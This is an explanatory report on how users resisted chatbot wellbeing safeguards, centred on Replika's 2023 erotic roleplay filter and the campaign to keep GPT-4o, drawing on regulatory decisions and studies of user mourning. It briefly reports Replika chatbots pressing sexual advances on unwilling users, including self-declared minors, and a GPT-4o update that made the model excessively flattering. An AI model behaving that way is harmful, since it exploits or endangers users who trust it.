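# User backlash against AI wellbeing safeguards and its effect on company policy

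## What wellbeing safeguards are and how they change a chatbot

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. Most current ones run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Many people use chatbots for homework, code or letters, while others talk to one every day as a friend, partner or confidant. Companion apps are built for ongoing personal conversation with an AI character, though people form similar bonds with general assistants.

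A wellbeing safeguard is a restriction or change to a chatbot whose stated aim is to protect users' mental health, safety or relationships. Examples include a block on sexual roleplay and a rule that keeps teenagers out of certain chats. These safeguards usually come after people have formed a relationship with a character, so they can also take away something those people value. Since 2023, some of those users have organised to get it back.

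Five companies come up repeatedly in this report. Luka makes Replika, a companion app in which each user shapes an AI friend or partner. OpenAI makes the general assistant ChatGPT and the models behind it, including GPT-4o, a 2024 model that many users grew fond of. Character.AI lets users create their own chatbot characters (Dent, 2026, *Character.AI just filed for bankruptcy, and former foe Disney may buy it*). ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, runs the assistant Doubao, which until July 2026 offered custom agents, characters whose persona and voice the user defined. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published unusually detailed reasons for retiring old ones.

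### The layers behind a character

A chatbot's personality comes from several systems working together. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, in *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* ("When an AI companion company dies", 2026), lists a persona setting, a base model, a memory system and a set of safety rules, and adds that a product update can change any of them without the user knowing. Many products now also use a router and an age gate to determine which version of the chatbot a given message or person reaches.

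The base model, as the term is loosely used in this field, is the finished network that a company runs underneath its product. It affects every reply, including sentence length, humour, how readily the chatbot agrees and how soon it offers advice. A new model therefore changes how all the replies feel, often in ways that users struggle to name. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Character.AI introduced a model called PipSqueak 2, users described familiar characters as repetitive and unlike their former selves. A company can also alter a model and keep its name. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

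Persona instructions are text that the model receives before the conversation starts. In a companion app, the user or the character's creator writes much of this text, and the company adds its own, called the system prompt. Changing a prompt doesn't require retraining the model. In January 2026, OpenAI used a prompt update to make the default personality of its GPT-5.2 Instant model more conversational, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Users notice a change in the chatbot's manner and can sometimes undo part of it with settings for warmth or emoji.

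A chatbot's memory depends on separate software, because the model itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. The software stores old messages and facts and gives the model a selection of them with each new message. If that selection shrinks, the character stops using a nickname or asks again about a sister it has discussed for months. Companies can also shorten the chat history that users see. Chai, another companion app, experimented with showing only the last 14 days of chat, and users objected that they liked to reread and resume older conversations.

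A content filter checks the user's message, the draft reply or both, and blocks or replaces anything that breaks a rule. It mostly affects conversations about certain subjects. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) recounts that after Replika filtered out erotic roleplay in 2023, users called their companions "cold" and "lobotomized". Companies also train caution into the model itself, so a safeguard can be part of the model rather than a separate filter that could be switched off. For example, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant in October 2025 to recognise signs of distress and point people to crisis services. Fortune (2026) reported that some users who preferred GPT-4o attributed the different feel of a later model partly to added guardrails.

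Safety routing automatically sends a message or conversation to a more cautious model when it is judged sensitive. The router assigns each message to one of several models. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI previews new safety features for ChatGPT* (2025) describes a version that detects acute distress and passes the message to a model built for slower, step-by-step reasoning. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the switch happens message by message, that it is temporary, and that ChatGPT names the active model when asked. A user who does not ask may notice only that one reply differs in tone from the rest of a familiar chat.

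An age gate applies stricter rules to younger users or blocks them from using a feature. It relies on age assurance, meaning any method of estimating or verifying age, from predicting it based on behaviour to checking selfies and identity documents. Under principles OpenAI adopted in December 2025, ChatGPT should refuse sexualised or violent immersive roleplay with teenagers. An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager gets the same restrictions and may have to prove their age to remove them.

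### One message under three conditions

These layers fail in different ways, as an invented example shows. A woman has talked for a year with a chatbot playing Tobias, a lighthouse keeper she created, who calls her Moth. One evening she tells him she has had an awful day and asks whether she can lean on him for a minute. Tobias replies, "Mind the wet coat, Moth. There. Was it your sister again, or the bus?"

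Now suppose the company adds a filter against physical affection and changes nothing else. Tobias answers the same request with "Moth, I can't do that, but I'm glad you told me. Do you want to talk about your day?" He still talks about other subjects as he did before, so when she asks what is for supper instead, he answers, "Herring. It is always herring."

Suppose next that the company keeps the rules but replaces the model. Tobias writes, "Of course, Moth. I put my arm around you and hold you close. It sounds like today was really hard. Is this about your sister? I'm here to listen." He has granted the request and remembered the sister, but when he is asked about supper, he says, "Tonight I'm making a hearty fish stew! What's your favourite comfort food?"

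A user can say exactly what the filter took away, but she can't point to any function missing from the new model. A support agent who checked her account would find the persona, memory and permissions in order. A company may introduce a filter and a new model on the same day, which leaves her no reliable way to tell their effects apart.

### Why a saved chat does not save the character

Companies that withdraw a character often let users keep the conversations. A log preserves what the character said, but not the process that would produce its next answer. That process depends on the model's internal settings (its weights), the instructions, the memory software and the safety rules. 爱范儿 makes this point about Doubao, some of whose users rebuilt their agents elsewhere and found that the voice, way of speaking and memory no longer matched. Another model can imitate a long log, sometimes well,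 but it falls back on its own patterns wherever the log offers no example.

The log may even continue without the old character. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, existing conversations stayed in users' accounts and newer models took over the replies, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Whether users are then still talking to the same interlocutor is partly a philosophical question. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that users talk to a virtual entity tied to a conversation's thread of memory, not to the abstract model. Many GPT-4o users would give the thread less weight than he does, since they wanted the model back.

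Character.AI's bankruptcy illustrates what must be transferred together for users to keep their chatbot characters. The company filed for protection from its creditors on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). On 2 December it named a buyer for the platform. The sale covers the app and the models, and user data will also transfer so that adults can keep using their characters and chat histories without interruption, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). No accounts of users under 18 will transfer. A court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

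Retiring a model means removing it from a product so that users can no longer select it. The company may still keep the model's weights. In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. A company that has kept the weights can put a retired model back into service, so meeting a demand for its return depends more on policy and money than on technical feasibility.

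### The app and the developer interface

A company can also withdraw a model from one group of people and keep it available to another. Consumers use the model through an app such as ChatGPT, where OpenAI adds its own instructions, memory, routing and age checks. Developers use it through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send text to the model and receive an answer. They supply the persona and build the memory themselves. The caution that the company trained into the model is present in both cases.

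OpenAI retires models from ChatGPT and its API on separate schedules, so GPT-4o remained available through the API after it left ChatGPT. OpenAI removed it from the standard ChatGPT menu on 13 February 2026, though some business and education customers kept it in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April. In the API, "GPT-4o" was a family of versions, as VentureBeat pointed out when OpenAI announced the end of one of them, chatgpt-4o-latest. That chat version shut down on 17 February, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Two others, dated August and November 2024, remain available to developers until 14 January 2027 on OpenAI's current schedule.

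Someone who misses a companion can regain access to a version of the model through the API if they can program or find a third-party app that connects to it, and are willing to pay for use. They still have to rebuild the persona and memories, and the available version may not be the one they knew.

### Five kinds of safeguard

Sorted by what the company does, the safeguards fall into five kinds.

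- Removing a feature leaves the companion in place and takes away one thing it could do. Replika's filter on erotic roleplay is the standard case.
- Replacing a model keeps the account, and often the persona and memory, but puts a different network underneath. The retirement of GPT-4o belongs here, to the extent that protection was among its aims.
- Rerouting sensitive messages leaves the preferred model on the menu while another model answers some of what the user writes. OpenAI announced its plan for this in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025).
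- Excluding an age group changes little for everyone else. Character.AI ended open-ended chat, meaning free-form conversation as opposed to guided stories or games, for users under 18 in late 2025.
- Closing a service removes every layer together. It can end a whole app or, as with Doubao's custom agents, one companion function inside a product that carries on.

The kind of measure is a poor guide to how much a user loses. Do and colleagues examined 30 changes on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, made for any reason, and classified them by what happened to the user's access. They grouped the removal of GPT-4o with complete shutdowns because in both cases a recognisable entity disappears. They also judged that 22 of the 30 changes removed or substantially restricted something that had sustained the user's relationship with the chatbot. These included all five restrictions on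 the scope of conversation, such as safety routing, even though users could still open the app and chat. The removal of two apps from Apple's phones did not count, because users could reach the same companions another way.

Their list cannot show how often safeguards provoke protest, because it includes only changes that drew a documented negative reaction or took a companion or service away from users entirely.

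### Mixed motives

Whether a change counts as a wellbeing safeguard depends on its stated aim, and companies have several aims at once. Do and colleagues attributed 15 of their 30 changes to safety or regulatory compliance, 11 to commercial or organisational circumstances and five to product development, with one change counted twice. They relied on the reasons that companies gave or the press reported. Their broad safety category also includes copyright claims against Character.AI's personas and app store rules, which may have little to do with mental health.

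Model retirements are the hardest to classify, because a company has reasons to retire even harmless models. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number it serves, and its *Model deprecations* page gives capacity for new releases as the reason for retiring old ones. Offering fewer models also makes the menu simpler. When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement, it cited improvements in newer models and said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not mention harm. But according to people briefed on the decision, cited in a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima, officials said internally that they were dropping the model partly because they found its potential for harmful outcomes difficult to contain.

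Legal risk makes a company's motive harder to judge, but it doesn't necessarily rule out a concern for users. A company that fears a lawsuit over a user's death has a financial reason to prevent the next death. A useful test is whether the company would have done the same thing at the same time if users had not been in danger.

The best evidence would be internal records from before the decision, such as risk assessments or a comparison of how often the old model and its replacement mishandled a crisis. Explanations a company offers once it faces criticism are weaker evidence, because by then it wants to look careful. The account of OpenAI's meetings is the right type of evidence, but it is second-hand and anonymous.

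Outsiders can also check whether a measure fits the danger. OpenAI retired GPT-4o on the same day as GPT-4.1, which it had promoted for coding, so the retirement looks like routine maintenance. OpenAI also left GPT-4o in the API, which suggests it did not think the model was too dangerous to run anywhere. That decision is harder to interpret, though, because a worry about long personal chats in a consumer app could justify closing the app version alone.

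The length of notice is another clue to whether safety or compliance concerns hastened a model's retirement. OpenAI promises developers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and at least three for specialised variants such as chat versions, unless safety or compliance requires it to act faster. It gave about three months' notice for the chat version of GPT-4o, which is the ordinary period. It also gave three months for the versions due to close in January 2027. That looks short for generally available models, but GPT-4.1 received the same notice, and OpenAI has published no safety reason for either.

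A change is also better evidence of a protective motive, at least in principle, when the company gives up more to make it. By that measure, Character.AI's exclusion of minors, which turned away a large group of devoted users, is stronger evidence than the retirement of GPT-4o, a model few people selected. The inference is weaker for companion apps, because long conversations use computing power and the most attached users can be the most expensive to serve. Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month by the time it filed for bankruptcy, according to Reuters figures cited by 爱范儿, so some of the users it turned away may have been costing it money.

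## Removing a feature and restoring it for existing users: Replika, 2023

In early February 2023, Luka stopped Replika's chatbots from taking part in erotic roleplay, in which a user and a chatbot take turns writing a sexual scene. Seven weeks later, it restored the feature for people who had accounts before February, but not for those who joined later. The case is easy to follow because the company changed one main function, reversed itself once and said a good deal about why.

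### How Replika sold intimacy

Eugenia Kuyda, Luka's founder and chief executive, has described Replika as a friend from the start. She had earlier built a chatbot from the messages of a friend who had died (PC Gamer, *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial*, 2023). By early 2023, many subscribers were paying for romance. Luka said it had 2 million users, including 250,000 subscribers, according to the Reuters report *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023). For $69.99 a year, a user could make the chatbot a romantic partner and get extras such as voice calls. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) also lists a lifetime plan at $299.99 and puts the share of users in a romantic relationship with their Replika at roughly half. Erotic roleplay was part of the paid version.

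Luka's advertising went further than romance. PC Gamer's writer had seen advertisements in late 2022 that offered "NSFW pics" and "hot roleplay". A Luka representative told him that one romance-themed advertisement had run for less than two weeks. Kuyda told Tong that the company had briefly advertised NSFW pictures during an experiment with "hot selfies" from the chatbots, and that she did not consider them sexual because the characters were not fully naked. She denied that the company had lured people with promises of sex. But Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, told Tong that sexting was part of the business model and that Luka emphasized it after seeing that it could raise subscriptions. Rodichev was by then running another chatbot company, so his account calls for some caution, but it fits the advertisements better than Kuyda's does.

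Other users complained that their Replikas were too sexual. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, traced these complaints back to 2021, when people reported that their Replikas kept trying to start sexual scenes after the users had said no. Some reviewers wrote that this happened even after they told the app they were underage, or while they were using the free version, which was not supposed to include erotic content. One reviewer wrote "My AI sexually harassed me" around January 2023, when Vice ran a longer report.

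Luka had a safety problem before any regulator acted. Much of it involved chatbots that made unwanted sexual advances to users, including some who said they were children. A company could try to fix that by training the chatbot not to initiate sexual conversation and by checking users' ages. A filter that blocks sexual conversation for everyone also addresses the unwanted advances, but it takes the feature away from adults who chose it.

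### The Italian order and the unannounced filter

On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an order (*Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023*) finding that Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender. Nothing blocked users who openly said they were minors, and the chatbot gave children replies that were wholly unsuitable for their age. The Garante was also concerned that an app promising to improve users' mood might increase the risk to emotionally vulnerable people.

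The Garante ordered Luka under privacy law to stop processing the data of users in Italy. Luka's privacy policy did not explain how it used children's data, and under Italian law children cannot make a contract for a service of this kind. The order took effect on receipt, and Luka had 20 days to report back. De Freitas and colleagues mistakenly describe the 20 days as the deadline for complying. The order did not require Luka to remove erotic roleplay. Luka complied by blocking access from Italy.

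At about the same time, users in other countries found that their Replikas no longer joined in with sexual messages and instead gave replies such as "Let's do something we're both comfortable with." De Freitas and colleagues date the change to 3 February. Luka had published no warning or release notes. Cole reported in *'It's Hurting Like Hell'* (Vice, 2023) that many users learned what had happened about a week later, when the administrator of a Facebook group wrote that Luka had confirmed erotic roleplay was "dead".

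The Decoder's article *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats* relayed reports that the filter sometimes also interrupted non-erotic talk about the relationship. Luka told PC Gamer that it had found and fixed several bugs in the new filters, and that it was also moving to a more advanced conversation model. Some users said ordinary conversation had become worse too, which either the filters or the model change could explain.

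Users posted screenshots of the refusals on Reddit and Facebook and demanded the old version back. Some shared ways around the filter, and others left one-star reviews, which lowered the app's Google Play rating to 3.3 in the PC Gamer writer's region. Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention services. Tong's interviewees included Travis Butterworth, a 47-year-old leatherworker in Denver who had spent three years with a Replika named Lily Rose and had designated her his wife in the app. "Lily Rose is a shell of her former self," he said. He found the isolation hardest, because he did not know how to tell the people around him that he was grieving. On the forums he met a woman who was mourning her own chatbot, and the two began roleplaying together by text.

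The users' other grievance was about money. They had bought subscriptions after seeing advertisements for sexual content, and Luka then removed that content without notice. Kuyda replied that the company had "never promised any adult content", which is hard to reconcile with the advertisements, even as she described them. The complaint doesn't depend on whether a person can have a relationship with a chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues collected posts from Replika forums on Reddit and found that the number mentioning refunds rose from 3 before the change to 321 after it. Some subscribers reported getting their money back, according to *Why Replika chatbot stopped flirting with users*.

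### Kuyda's reasons for the removal

Kuyda gave her first full explanation to Vice in mid-February. She said Replika's purpose had always been friendship, but that AI-generated text had grown to 80 or 90 per cent of the conversation. According to Motherboard's later summary of the interview, some users then began romantic relationships, which the chatbots took further. Kuyda also said unfiltered models were hard to make safe for everyone. PC Gamer reported that the company was then adamant that it would not remove the filter.

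In March she told Tong that she had felt a need to set safety and ethical standards before anyone forced her to. She wanted to allow nothing beyond "PG-13 romance", after the American film rating that cautions parents of children under 13. She denied that the Italian order or investor pressure had influenced the decision.

Some evidence supports her denial. The order covered only Italy, where Luka had already shut the service, so a worldwide filter did not help it comply. Users had also complained of harassment for two years. But the filter appeared within days of the order, and Luka later told the regulator something different. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* ("Decision of 10 April 2025") summarises a letter of 31 March 2023 in which Luka listed its limits on sexual conversation among the steps it had taken with specific reference to the order. That letter is not strong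 evidence either, because Luka was asking the Garante to lift the restriction and had good reason to make its conduct look responsive. The order probably hastened a change that Luka had other reasons to make, though this inference is based mostly on the timing.

### The switch back for older accounts

Kuyda announced the reversal on the evening of Friday 24 March 2023. Later accounts disagree about the date, but reports from that weekend confirm this one. A Reuters story published by Inquirer Technology on Sunday 26 March, *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* (2023), dated her Facebook post to Friday evening. Motherboard also reported a Reddit post on Friday.

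Anyone who had signed up before 1 February could now switch back to the earlier version of their chatbot. For newer users, who did not have this option, Kuyda promised a separate app for romantic relationships, which Luka would develop with relationship experts and psychologists.

Her reasoning had changed. She wrote that users told a similar story, in which their Replika lost its personality after the February update and the relationship ended as a result, and that the only remedy was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". In effect, she had accepted that taking an intimate companion away from someone causes a harm that never offering one does not. She did not withdraw the argument about safety, which still applied to new users.

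That is a reasonable case for legacy access, which lets existing users keep an older version after the default has changed. But eligibility depended on when people had joined, regardless of whether they were at risk. An adult who signed up in March was refused even if he knew exactly what he wanted, while a 15-year-old who had opened an account in January formally qualified. The Garante later concluded that Luka had not checked any user's age up to 2 February, although Luka maintained that its mobile app already had an age gate. If the Garante was right, every eligible account was opened without an age check.

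On the Saturday, Kuyda told Reuters that a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had switched back, according to Inquirer Technology. This figure may understate how many users objected to the change, because the option was less than a day old and many of the people eligible had presumably never paid or had stopped using the app. If all 2 million users counted as eligible, each percentage point would mean 20,000 people, about five times the number who posted in the Replika forums on Reddit during January and February.

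Butterworth heard the news on Reddit and switched Lily Rose back at three in the morning. "It feels wonderful to have her back," he said. But he now worried that the developers would forget her as an obsolete model. Legacy access keeps an old version available but doesn't oblige anyone to maintain it.

A week after the announcement, Luka described the same policy to the Garante as a restriction. In its letter of 31 March, the company said it had limited sexual conversation to people who were active users on 1 February and excluded new ones. This was accurate, as was the announcement, which had told users what they were getting back.

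### What later users got and how the Italian case ended

In February 2023, users complained of losing a feature they had paid for. In May, Luka told the Garante that it had put romantic content behind a paywall and disabled sexually explicit content for new users. In June, it proposed a stricter arrangement for Italy, where no users would have sexual conversations and romance would be available only in the paid version. Luka argued that the payment card would help protect children by serving as an additional age check.

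There is little evidence on Replika's policy since then. Desde Abajo's *Mi novia es una IA y me ha dejado* (2026) ("My girlfriend is an AI and she has left me") reports that the company says it has limited explicit romantic content and added warnings against emotional dependence. If that is right, the default has stayed close to the limit Kuyda set in 2023.

On 22 June 2023 the Garante suspended its block on six conditions, including an age gate, a plan to keep out under-18s and a way for users to report inappropriate replies. It kept the case open, and in February 2024 it formally accused Luka of breaches as of 2 February 2023. Luka did not reply. In April 2025 the Garante found that, as of 2 February 2023, Luka had failed to identify a legal basis for its uses of personal data, inform users properly and verify their ages.

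In a press statement on 19 May 2025, the Garante announced a €5 million fine and a new inquiry into how Luka trained the model behind Replika. An appeal against the decision was pending at the time. Boles (2026) writes in the Harvard Gazette article *Chatbot attachment issues* that the app remains banned in Italy, but this is hard to reconcile with the Garante's decision, which records that the ban was suspended.

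The technical findings in that decision are relevant to whether the filter was the right safeguard, because they show that two years after Luka removed erotic roleplay for adults worldwide, it still had not properly fixed the weakness that prompted the Italian order. By April 2025 Luka had an age gate that made rejected users wait 24 hours before trying another birth date, but the Garante's staff found that users could avoid the wait with a private browsing window and a new email address, even a non-existent one. A child who had registered with a false birth date could later enter the true one in the profile and keep chatting. The app asked users to confirm their age only when they gave an unmistakable signal, such as plainly stating that they were under 18.

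### Identity discontinuity

Another user, Andrew McCarroll, told Tong, "The person I knew is gone." De Freitas and colleagues explain such remarks through identity discontinuity, the perception that a companion is no longer the same individual after a change, and compare the experience to a sudden divorce. They take the idea from research on how people judge whether someone is still the same person, which found that changes in morality or personality mattered more than changes in memories or desires, including when people judged loved ones with neurodegenerative disease. If users judge chatbots in the same way, one that still remembers everything but now responds coldly can seem like a stranger.

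Another explanation is that customers were annoyed at losing something they valued and expressed it dramatically. One of the team's surveys tried to separate the two explanations. The team recruited 120 Replika users through the app's official Reddit and Discord communities, with help from Replika's chief executive. Each participant imagined that seven things had ceased to exist: their Replika, a pet, and their favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant and car. They rated disappointment and mourning separately on 100-point scales. Participants expected to be no more disappointed at losing the Replika than the app or the car, but they expected to mourn it more than anything else except the pet. The average mourning ratings were 75 for the pet, 64 for the Replika and 47 for the brand.

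The researchers express these gaps as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The gap in mourning was 0.57 between Replika and the brand, and 0.45 between the pet and Replika. The survey supports the idea that people expect losing a companion to feel different from losing a product. But nobody in the study had to lose anything, and people are not always good at predicting how they will feel.

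### Experiments on coldness, reversal and improvement

To test cause and effect, the team ran an experiment with people from Prolific, a paid survey panel. After exclusions, 320 users of various companion apps remained, most of whom thought of the chatbot as a friend and did not subscribe. All of them read that the company had updated the app. One group read that the companion behaved as before, and the other read that it rejected attempts to spend time together and acted coldly but was otherwise unchanged. Half of each group also read that users could return to the original companion.

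| Imagined update | Mourning, no way back | Mourning, option to switch back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |

Coldness had a large effect. The option to switch back reduced mourning by about 12 points (*d* = 0.44), but even with that option, people mourned a cold companion far more than an unchanged one (*d* = 0.92) and were much more likely to see it as a different individual (*d* = 1.99). When nothing had changed, offering the option slightly increased mourning (*d* = 0.40). The researchers suggest that the offer made people suspect a hidden difference.

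This is the best evidence so far that restoration of the kind Luka offered can help, though it also suggests that not making the change would help more. The study may overstate how much Luka's restoration helped, because participants learned of the change and the option to undo it on the same page. Replika's users waited seven weeks, and for most of that time the company told them the feature would not return.

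A further experiment, with 302 companion users, tested whether improvements could have the same effect. One group imagined that their companion now understood language much better. Another imagined that it could now talk with more than 8,000 other people at once and was deeply in love with over 600 of them. Both groups agreed that the new version was technically more capable. Mourning averaged 14 in a group whose companion had not changed, 21 with better language (*d* = 0.36) and 40 with the many lovers (*d* = 1.01). Better language alone made the companion seem noticeably less like the same individual (*d* = 1.18), but users were mostly untroubled by this and minded much more when the change affected the relationship.

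In both experiments, a statistical analysis linked the update to mourning through identity discontinuity. The evidence for that link is weaker than the evidence for the effect of the update itself, because participants answered the questions about identity and mourning together, in random order, and the analysis cannot establish which came first. A person who feels bereaved might say "it's not him any more" to express that feeling. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) treats a judgement about continuity only as a possible link between an update and a sense of loss. In its account, users can absorb small mismatches into their existing picture of the companion, but feel loss when several defining traits change together.

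### What users wrote when it happened

De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts by 3,784 people in Replika forums on Reddit during January and February 2023, using software to classify each post by sentiment and emotion. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before 3 February to 141 a day after it. Positive posts also rose, from 24 to 60 a day, but many of the apparently joyful ones were irony, nostalgia or tips for getting around the filter.

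The team made two comparisons to rule out ordinary causes. In 2023 the daily share of negative posts was 11 percentage points higher after 3 February than before, while in the same weeks of 2022 it fell by one point (*d* = 1.84). After a different Replika update in June 2023, it fell by four points (*d* = 1.87). These very large effects compare days, not people. They mean that the forums had almost no normal days after the filter, but they don't measure how badly the average user felt.

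Posts containing terms from a mental health word list, such as "I want to die", increased from 4 to 63, or from 0.13 to 0.65 per cent of the total. The rate rose fivefold, though from a very low base, and there were five times as many posts about refunds. The researchers also read 100 of the posts that the software had labelled as sad. Sixty linked the sadness to changes in the Replika, and 40 described losing it entirely.

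The analysis did not follow individuals, so some of the increase may have come from people who posted only because they were angry, or who arrived after the story reached the press. The posts also stop at the end of February, more than three weeks before Luka restored the feature, so they can't show whether restoration ended the distress or whether anyone was still unwell months later.

A larger study by De Freitas and colleagues appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in September 2026. According to Boles, it covered 54,861 posts from Replika and ChatGPT forums in the 30 days before and after each of two updates. The second was OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, which many users of its older models also experienced as a loss. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 per cent in the Replika forums and from 20 to 33 per cent in the ChatGPT forums. About 20 per cent of Replika posts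 and 15 per cent of ChatGPT posts that expressed an attachment-related loss also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

The Replika figures don't entirely match those in the earlier paper, whose daily averages imply a rise from roughly 25 to 38 per cent. The two analyses give similar levels after the filter but different levels before it. The later study may have used different posts or a different classifier. Both analyses show a rise, but its size is less certain.

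Replika and ChatGPT differ in too many ways to credit OpenAI's advance notice for the milder reaction in the ChatGPT forums, even though Luka gave no notice. Replika's users had mostly come for companionship, and many of them experienced the filter as a sexual rejection, while ChatGPT's forums include many people who use it for work.

### Who the studies describe

In another survey, De Freitas and colleagues asked 101 people from Replika forums to rate eight relationships, from a stranger to a close family member, for closeness, support and satisfaction. Their Replika scored higher than a close friend on all three, and only a close family member scored higher than the Replika. Respondents felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, which the researchers took as a possible sign that respondents were more reclusive than average.

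None of the samples represents Replika's users as a whole. Volunteers in this survey averaged 31 years old, while those in the mourning survey, whom the team recruited from the official communities, averaged 51. De Freitas told Boles that he doesn't know how much the results reflect the users, who may have fewer offline friends, and how much they reflect the design of the apps. He expects forum users to react more strongly than the average person.

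Researchers also disagree about what to call these bonds. In attachment theory, developed to describe close human relationships, attachment has four signs: wanting to stay near someone, distress at separation, turning to them for comfort, and drawing enough security from them to manage in the wider world. According to Harvard D3, De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all four, though one of the studies cited for this involved only 14 Replika users. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies, which concluded that the studies do not demonstrate true attachment or a behavioural addiction. The reaction to Replika's filter is mainly evidence of the second sign, distress at separation.

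The posts are weaker evidence of illness. No clinician assessed the people who wrote them, and a message that includes the word "depressed" may describe a bad evening or a long-standing condition. To find out whether the filter caused lasting harm, researchers would have needed to follow the same users for months and have a measure of their mental health from before February 2023. A fair judgement of the safeguard would also count the people it protected, such as children and adults who had received unsolicited sexual messages. They had less reason to post about the filter.

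## How users organised to keep GPT-4o

The #keep4o campaign, named after a hashtag on X, began in August 2025 and was still going in October 2026. Its supporters wanted to keep GPT-4o, a whole model in a general assistant, whereas Replika's users had protested about one function of a companion app. The campaign drew in people who used GPT-4o for work as well as people who thought of it as a friend or partner.

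On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. The next day, Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, found that the loss of GPT-4o was the biggest single complaint in a question-and-answer thread with OpenAI's team on Reddit's r/ChatGPT forum. Within days, OpenAI let paying subscribers select the model again. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* ("Eight months after its removal, the campaign to save GPT-4o is somehow still going", 2026), a history of the campaign by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, counts this as the campaign's only victory.

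### From complaints to a campaign

After users won GPT-4o back, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would watch how many people used the old models before deciding how long to keep them. In late September, users noticed that a different model was answering some of the messages they had sent to GPT-4o. The organisers of one petition, *Keep GPT‑4o as a Separate Legacy Model*, asked OpenAI's support desk whether this was a bug, and said they were told it was expected behaviour. They asked for "no hidden switches".

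On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The hashtag trended again, and users filled r/ChatGPTcomplaints, another Reddit forum, with pleas (PiunikaWeb, 2026). Posting was highest around the retirement, exceeding its first peak in August.

The economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between leaving a service that gets worse ("exit") and complaining about it ("voice") offers one explanation for the escalation. Many campaigners believed that their companion existed only in GPT-4o. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Someone who believes this cannot take their companion to a competitor, so they can only complain. This explanation fits many of the posts, but some people also tried exit. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described users who were making their own substitutes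 before the deadline.

### Tactics and demands

The largest petition, on Change.org, asked OpenAI to keep GPT-4o available in ChatGPT and the API. It had 23,930 signatures on 11 October 2026. It dates from April 2025, four months before the first removal, so the total does not measure the reaction to any one decision. A smaller petition, *Let Users Choose*, proposed adults-only access, an optional paid tier and clear user responsibility for what happened in the chats. These proposals respond to the safety case for retirement, which many other appeals rejected.

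Campaigners also tried to put financial pressure on OpenAI. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), dated 10 February, demanded legacy access, the release of the model and a signed apology. It said members would begin a "Global Cancellation Strike" on 13 February unless OpenAI agreed by the end of the previous day. Some users posted screenshots of cancelled subscriptions, but these don't show how many people took part. OpenAI retired GPT-4o as scheduled. On 28 February, about thirty people held a vigil outside the company's San Francisco headquarters, with hundreds of paper cranes and printed messages from users whom GPT-4o had helped.

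The same press release called on the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and the Senate's banking committee to investigate OpenAI for deceiving its customers. Two campaigners also prepared a survey report for the justice departments of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. The report's title page names both departments, but this does not show that anyone filed a complaint with them or received an answer.

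As the chances of getting GPT-4o back into ChatGPT shrank, more campaigners asked OpenAI to publish its weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware could run it. *Save GPT-4o*, a petition started on 2 February, asked OpenAI to release them for non-commercial research and had 472 signatures by October. Another petition, *Open Source GPT-4o*, had 1,234 by the day after the retirement (Damore, 2026, *Open Source GPT-4o Petition*).

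In late July, a coalition called opensource4o, led by an Austrian digital rights organisation, asked OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o under a licence that allows almost any use. It argued that OpenAI's own 2024 assessment had rated GPT-4o a low risk for cyberattacks, biological weapons and autonomous action. Those categories do not cover emotional reliance, the danger in dispute. Publication would also be irreversible, because OpenAI could not add a safeguard to copies other people were running. As a fallback, the coalition asked OpenAI to promise not to delete the weights.

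In May, the #Keep4o Community (2026) sent OpenAI a case file with the most detailed plan for keeping GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Users would pay an extra fee for a frozen version of the model and accept a daily limit on how much text it processed. The group argues that a frozen model needs no further training, so fees would only have to cover the cost of running it. That leaves out legal liability, which could be large for a model already at the centre of lawsuits.

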